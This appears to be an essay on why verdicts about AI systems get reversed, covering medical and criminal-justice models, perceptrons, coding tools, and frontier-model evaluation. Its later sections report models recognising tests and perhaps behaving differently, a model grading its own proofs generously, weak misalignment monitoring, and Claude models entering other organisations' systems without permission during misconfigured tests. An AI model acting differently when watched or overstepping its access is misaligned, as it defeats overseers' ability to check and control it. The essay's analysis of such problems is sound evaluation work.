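| AI coding tools | Make programmers faster (2022) | A timed exercise, counts of output, self-reports | METR's trial with experienced developers | 3 years | Newer agents probably save time; nobody knows how much |
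| AI mathematics | Cannot write proofs (2025) | Low olympiad marks | Gold-medal scores, then solutions to open problems | 4 months | AI solves major open problems |

Search-based flu tracking and Epic's sepsis model each took about five years to recover some of their reputation. Mammography software took 11 years, and coding tools took seven months. For all but flu tracking, most of the recovery came from a newer product.

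The recent reversals were faster, but the table exaggerates the trend because it includes only verdicts that have already been reversed. A verdict from 2025 could appear in it only if it was reversed almost immediately, whereas one from 1998 could have taken up to 28 years.

### Five causes and the cases that fit them badly

Some verdicts changed because the same system was tested on new data. Epic reported good results from its own test of its first sepsis model, but the Michigan team ran the same software on other patients and got much worse results. COVID-19 models also failed on X-rays from new sources. The system did not change between the tests, so a reversal like this usually means the first verdict went beyond its evidence. Even the sepsis case was not purely a change of data, because the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently.

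Early mammography software is an even more mixed case, because the studies of everyday practice used new patients and also addressed the new question of whether the software helped radiologists find more cancers.

A change of measure alone reversed the COMPAS verdict. ProPublica and Northpointe used the same defendants and arrests, so more records of the same kind could not have settled their dispute. A change of measure also improved the verdict on Epic's first model. The model predicted poorly in Michigan, but the trial in Cleveland measured how soon patients got antibiotics, and they got them somewhat sooner when the model was used.

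A fairer comparison partly restored the reputation of Google Flu Trends. Kandula and Shaman compared its estimates with what officials knew at the time, instead of with figures that took weeks to complete. METR also made a fairer comparison than most earlier ones, between the same developers' work with and without AI, but it made the tools look worse.

A changed environment made the original flu model inaccurate in 2009, when people with swine flu searched for different words. The environment also changed for the COVID-19 imaging models, as swab tests removed most of the need for them without making them less accurate.

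The last cause is that a new system replaces an old one but keeps its name or reputation. This explains most of the change in the verdicts on coding tools and mathematics, where the old and new findings can both be true. "AI slows programmers down" referred to early-2025 tools, but a reader in late 2026 will think of the agents programmers use now. People can also give a new system too much credit if they compare its results with the old system's results from other hospitals, as they might with Epic's new model.

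Several reversals fit none of the five causes. They came from re-examining the original evidence, which should count as a sixth. The reviewers who discredited the COVID-19 models read the published papers, without collecting new scans, and found that the methods were flawed or poorly documented. Thomas Bloom corrected OpenAI's claim about ten Erdős problems by explaining what "open" meant on his own website. Critics of Apple's puzzle study noticed that some of the puzzles had no solution. Re-examination is also the fastest route to a reversal, since nobody has to wait for new patients or a new model.

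GPT-2 is the hardest case to classify. The verdict was a forecast of harm, and it changed because people saw little harm. That is a kind of new data, but it is weak because misuse is hard to detect.

### How a research community closes a dispute

Some verdicts survive long after specialists have qualified them, as an older dispute within AI shows. The perceptron was a neural network from the late 1950s that learned to classify inputs by adjusting the weight given to each. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such machines had severe limits.

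The standard textbook example uses two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. A simple perceptron outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it should output 1 when exactly one input is 1.

1. When only x₁ is 1, the output must be 1, so w₁ > t. By the same argument, w₂ > t.
2. When both inputs are 0, the output must be 0, so t cannot be negative.
3. Adding the two weights gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t, which is at least t. The perceptron therefore outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, which is wrong.

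No choice of weights avoids the contradiction. But the limit no longer applies if the network has an intermediate unit whose output x₃ is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The rule x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ > 0.5 then gives the right answer for every input.

Many researchers nevertheless took the proofs to mean that neural networks in general had no future. In a 1996 article in *Social Studies of Science*, Mikel Olazaran argues that this "official" interpretation prevailed because a rival approach, symbolic AI, was becoming an established field with its own funding and authorities. Symbolic AI programs manipulate explicit symbols and rules instead of learning weights. Researchers close to the work still had considerable room to interpret the proofs differently. The official history changed when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

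Institutions may not be the whole explanation. *The Perceptron Controversy*, an online discussion of the episode, includes the counter-argument that the silicon needed for large neural networks would have been unaffordable anyway. If so, the verdict was partly right about what was practical at the time, though not for the reason people usually gave.

Triple Ampersand (2020) describes two ways of telling the perceptrons story, an "official-history mode" and a "research-area mode", which it takes from Olazaran and the sociologist Trevor Pinch. The distinction fits several of the eight cases. In the official history, Google Flu Trends failed, but researchers went on combining searches with official data. The public learned that COMPAS was biased, while researchers are still arguing over what bias means. The parallel is imperfect because none of these verdicts closed down a field as the one on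 perceptrons did. Work on sepsis alarms and mammography software continued and produced the later evidence.

Crude verdicts also have the advantage of being easy to repeat. "AI slows programmers down by 19%" fits in a headline. An accurate correction has to explain that the developers were experienced and knew the code, that the tools dated from early 2025, and that the follow-up data were unreliable. It also comes later, when fewer people are paying attention. Even a specialist review got METR's follow-up wrong.

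Retelling can also make a verdict cruder, as it did with OpenAI's tentative warning about GPT-2. These are only examples. Measuring a rate would require collecting the works that cite each original finding and counting how many also cite its correction.

### Who benefits from a strong verdict

Vendors have the most obvious incentive to exaggerate what a system can do, since a good AUROC sells software, but critics can also gain from exaggerating. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that companies, journalists, scholars and policymakers tend to assume that deployed AI works. They borrow the word "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy whose claims to profile voters alarmed the public. Its product was "barely better than chance"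 at assigning people the right personality scores.

Raji and colleagues think people should ask whether a system works before they ask whether it is fair, safe or easy to explain. Fairness researchers, for instance, often look for the best compromise between fairness and accuracy, which assumes the system was accurate before fairness constraints were added. The COMPAS dispute largely supports their view, since it was mostly about race until Dressel and Farid turned it towards accuracy two years later.

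Their advice to test the assumption that AI works applies equally to the assumption that it doesn't. In 2022 they called the fear of humans losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature", and thought that people worried about misuse of language models overlooked how limited the models were. Both views were reasonable given the evidence then, but a model that can find serious flaws in every major operating system works well enough to be misused.

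Academics are rewarded for surprising results, such as record scores or the failure of a famous product. Researchers may also be promoting an alternative, as Rudin was with simple published models. Journalists have little time and need a headline, and a ratio of error rates or a single percentage gives them one.

An incentive to make a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. ProPublica's main counts were correct, and Epic was right that its model had flagged 183 patients whose treatment was late. But an incentive is a reason to check the evidence more carefully and to ask what evidence is missing.

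### What eight chosen cases cannot show

These eight reversals cannot show how often verdicts fail, which could be one time in ten or one in a thousand. They also cannot show which cause is most common, since another eight cases could have a different mix of causes. Raji and colleagues face the same problem. They started with a database of over 800 incidents and controversies and kept 283 in which the technology itself had failed. A sample made up only of failures is useful for learning how AI fails, but it cannot support their statement that deployed systems "often" do not work.

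A less obvious bias is that these cases favor systems outsiders could check. ProPublica could study COMPAS because Florida has an open-records law, and the Michigan team had its own patients' records. Some hospitals that used COVID-19 software had signed agreements not to discuss it. If outsiders cannot test a product, the first verdict on it may stand for decades, so a long-standing reputation is weak evidence unless somebody has tried to overturn it.

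Hindsight also makes mistakes look easier to avoid than they were. A fair judgement depends on what people could have known at the time and how hard it would have been to find out. A routine correction would have prevented the worst of Google's flu errors in 2012–13. Nobody in 2008 could have known which words people would search for in the next pandemic. The COVID-19 researchers' use of children's X-rays falls in between, because the children's ages were on record but hard to trace.

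The last column of the table could also be revised. In 1975, a similar table would have listed neural networks as a failure.

### Models that change every few months

Frontier models are replaced faster than most of the systems in the table. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and its evaluation of the successor, Mythos 5.1, twelve weeks later, which is less time than a careful randomised trial usually takes.

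Tests also become too easy to measure the full ability of better models. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. The results showed a minimum level of ability, but METR would have needed harder tasks to establish an upper limit.

Test questions and their answers can also leak into the text used to train a model. One of METR's best-known measures, the time horizon, estimates how long a person would need for tasks that a model can complete with a given probability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a collection METR uses for this measure, have public solutions. It is unclear how many of those tasks METR used for the graph.

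Leakage could raise a score considerably. Suppose a model can solve half of a set of tasks without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 34% of them. It will get all of the leaked tasks right and half of the remaining 66%, so it will score 67% instead of 50%. Leakage does not necessarily create a false trend, though. If every model has memorised the same answers, all their scores are too high, but the later models are still better than the earlier ones. The trend is misleading if newer models have memorised more answers.

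In a January clarification (METR, 2026), one of the time-horizon study's main authors complained that many people overstate the measure's precision, but still believed in the core results. Time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, doubling every three and a half months. At that rate, a 50% error in any one estimate would shift the date at which models reached that level by only about two months.

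Open mathematical problems avoid the usual kind of leakage, provided that they really are open, which some of the listed Erdős problems were not.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. This matters most for safety tests, because a model could behave well in the test and differently elsewhere. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly on this point, arguing that awareness of being tested may have weakened the evidence that the model was safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

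Clean results can be much weaker evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model misbehaves in a share r of situations, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, so after 1,000 clean tests a researcher can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. But suppose the model recognised 900 of the tests and would have behaved well in those regardless. Only the other 100 then provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit rises to about 3%. If it recognised all 1,000, the tests set no upper limit on the rate.

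External validation exposed the shortcuts in the COVID-19 models because researchers could obtain X-rays without the misleading cues. It is much harder to build a test that a capable model cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

### A safety verdict without a record to check

The CDC eventually counted the doctor visits that Google had tried to estimate. No such record exists for the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. Suppose one expert puts the risk from a model at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%. The first expert gives a safe year a probability of 99% and the second gives it 90%, so a year without a catastrophe favours the first expert by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

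Lesser incidents provide a partial record, but it is hard to compile. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

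According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company found it in August while preparing transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other incidents as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but it relied on a Claude model to judge the behaviour of Claude models, and o3-mini had been very generous when grading its own mathematical proofs.

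Without a reliable record, a safety verdict depends heavily on the argument for it. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the company's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", while noting that the evidence might still support the old rating.

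Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

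The disagreement about reasons matters because the reason for a verdict affects how long it will last. If a model is safe because its training worked, a successor with the same training may be safe too, but if it is safe because it is not capable enough to do great harm, the verdict will no longer hold when a more capable model arrives.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", conveyed both parts of the finding.

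Outsiders also depend on the company for much of the evidence about what its models can do. To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and background evidence on earlier models. The information from Anthropic included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a small number of its own tests over ten working days.

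METR's reviews of a different danger, that AI will automate research and development, followed a similar course. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

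Anthropic gave METR much more access for the November work, but readers cannot check most of what METR saw. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. As with Rudin's confidential access to COMPAS, an independent expert can examine the evidence, but nobody else can check the expert's conclusion.

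### Forecasts that were too slow

Another way to judge verdicts on frontier models is to score old forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had predicted. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

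| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

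Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026, having earlier given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Part of the error was arithmetical. If a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, a forecaster who expects another two-point gain predicts 6% next year, while one who expects another doubling predicts 8%. Three years after the 4% score, their forecasts are 10% and 32%. Todd admits underrating this effect and expecting progress to fall back towards its slower pre-2024 pace.

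The choice of forecasts affects the score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions, and only one of the five settled by September had come true. The four misses included Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Famous predictions tend to be bold, and the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss, so its results are compatible with Todd's finding that company leaders were too early and nearly everyone else too late. Todd's set of forecasts is larger and includes some from panels that answered the same questions, which makes it better evidence about expectations in general.

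Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see "a growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. They had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. METR saw a milder version of the problem when Mythos 5 attempted an open-ended research task and made poor choices about what to measure and which information to prioritise.

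The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Most of the forecasts that AI beat by a wide margin concerned benchmarks whose answers a computer can check. Revenue is an important exception, since customers pay for work that nobody has turned into a benchmark. Most forecasters had expected no large effects on economy-wide output or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Kapoor and colleagues would expect that too, because they think organisations change more slowly than AI does.

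The main disagreement is about whether ability on checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks. Mathematics offers some evidence that it can. In early 2025, models that were good at final answers wrote terrible proofs, and by October 2026 experts accepted most of GPT-6 Astra's proofs. But a proof is either right or wrong, even when a person has to check it, and there is no comparable test of whether a research question was worth asking.

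The rejections are also hard to interpret without a comparison, since leading AI conferences reject most papers by people. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with better models. If they mix in papers by human researchers and hide who wrote which, the results will show how far behind the agents are and whether the gap is closing.
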